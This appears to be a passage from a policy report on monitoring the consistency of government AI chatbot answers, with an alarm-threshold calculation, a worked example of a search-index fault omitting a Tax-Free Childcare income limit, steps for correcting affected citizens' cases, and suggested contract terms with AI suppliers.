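Suppose the test set has 500 cases and the tester sends each one twice. In the first six months, an average of 20 pairs, or 4%, get different substantive answers. If n is the number of pairs and d the usual disagreement rate, a sensible alarm threshold is

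nd + 3√(nd(1 − d))

which is 20 + 3 × 4.4, or about 33 pairs. The alarm goes off at 34. In the seventh month, 41 pairs disagree, or 8.2%, so the tester investigates.

In 24 of the 41 pairs, one answer gives the income limit for Tax-Free Childcare and the other leaves it out. According to the records, the model and instructions are unchanged, but staff rebuilt the search index 12 days earlier. The passage with the limit no longer reaches the model, so the model now mentions the limit only in some runs. After staff repair the index and replay the whole set, 19 pairs disagree.

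The threshold is high because a service needs several alarms. If it tracked ten measures and used the usual 5% significance level, it would get about six false alarms a year. With this threshold, chance alone sets off a given alarm about 0.2% of the time, or roughly once in four years across ten measures. However, small changes can go unnoticed for a while. If the true disagreement rate rose from 4% to 6%, the alarm would go off in only about one month in four.

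The baseline should stay fixed. If the tester keeps recalculating the average from recent months, a service that gets slightly worse each month may never trigger the alarm.

The replay should also count wrong answers and failed positive controls, each with its own alarm. Gaps between groups need to be measured over a longer period. With 500 pairs and a disagreement rate of 4% between the two versions, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, too wide to detect a one-point gap. If the tester uses 500 new cases each month, combining a year's results narrows the margin to about 0.5 points, provided the cases include enough different names or other cues.

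A monthly test would have been far too slow for America.gov. With monthly tests, a change at a random time goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. A service used as much as GOV.UK Chat was before its official launch would receive more than 4,000 questions in that time. A daily test of 20 or 30 important questions can catch the largest changes, and the full set should run before every planned update.

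### Correcting equivalent cases

When a tester or a citizen finds an inconsistency, the public body should first prevent more people from receiving inconsistent answers. Until the fault is fixed, it can have the service give an approved answer on that topic or send those questions to staff.

It then has to find other people with equivalent cases. Staff should search the records by material facts and by the period of the fault, because a search for similar wording would miss people who put the same question differently. If 900 people in the example asked about Tax-Free Childcare during the 12 days, staff should check all 900 saved answers against the rule. Sending the questions again would not reliably show who got a wrong answer, because the service might now answer correctly.

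The body should replace a wrong decision even if the person affected never complained. In discretionary cases, one official or panel should decide all the affected applications again by the same written standard. Some people will have gained from the error. The body should not automatically take money back from them, and whether it may do so at all is a separate legal question.

The body should also tell people plainly what happened: "On 4 May our chatbot told you that you could keep Tax-Free Childcare. It did not mention that you lose it if your adjusted net income goes over £100,000." This matters most when a wrong answer discouraged someone from applying. If the service has no contact details, it can show the correction when the user next opens the app and publish a notice for everyone else.

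### What to put in the contract

A public body can do little of this unless its supplier cooperates. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, put a new contract clause for language models into force on 19 October 2026. Contractors must notify the government of model changes and remain responsible even when another company controls the model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also run its own automated assessments for bias and suspend the model at any time.

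The records clause requires systems that search for documents or reason in steps to make a summary of the recorded steps available, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, but a summary may not be enough to reproduce an answer. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause's definition of the government's output data also excludes metadata and logs. An agency that needs the logs should ask for them separately and export them before the contract ends.

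Existing purchasing checks do not cover unequal treatment. Kim and colleagues found in their study of public comments that the occupation gap varied by provider, and they point out that choosing a model also means choosing a level of fairness. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for security, does not evaluate fairness. GSA's later clause permits tests for bias but does not require models to pass them.

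A public body's own contract could include these terms:

- notice of every change to the model, its default settings or its filters, at least 30 days in advance except for urgent security fixes
- access to the old and new versions at the same time, so that staff can run the full test set on both
- permission to test automatically through the public interface, which Wang and colleagues warn that providers' terms may restrict
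- complete records for replay, in a format that another supplier can use
- maximum disagreement rates and group gaps on the body's own test set, with a right to return to the old version if the new one exceeds them.

The first term uses "every change" rather than "material change" because a supplier may regard an update as minor even though it changes the answers given to parents just below an income limit.

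GSA's March 2026 draft, described in Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), provides a precedent for access to both versions. A small council may not be able to negotiate such terms with a large AI company, but a central purchasing body could do so for many councils.
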